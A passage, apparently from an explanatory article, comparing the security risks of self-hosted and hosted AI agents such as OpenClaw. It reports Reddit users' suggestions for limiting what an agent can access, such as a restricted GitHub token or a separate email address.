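These numbers also can't show that self-hosting is more dangerous than hosting. They don't include how many people use OpenClaw, so they don't give a failure rate, and no equivalent collection exists for Muse, dots or Spark. OpenClaw's developers discuss many flaws in public, while a company may learn of flaws in its product through a private bug bounty and fix them without telling anyone.

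A hosted agent probably protects the renter better from outside attackers, because she is unlikely to install every update or notice an open port if she hosts it herself. A lawyer with confidential client files may reasonably worry more about the provider, its staff and court orders. Self-hosting suits that lawyer better if the model also runs locally and someone competent maintains the machine.

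The Reddit users in the study offered 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. The most common, at 27%, was to limit what the agent can access. One user recommended giving it its own GitHub token that only lets it propose code changes. The renter could similarly limit either kind of agent by giving it a separate email address and forwarding only the messages she wants it to handle.
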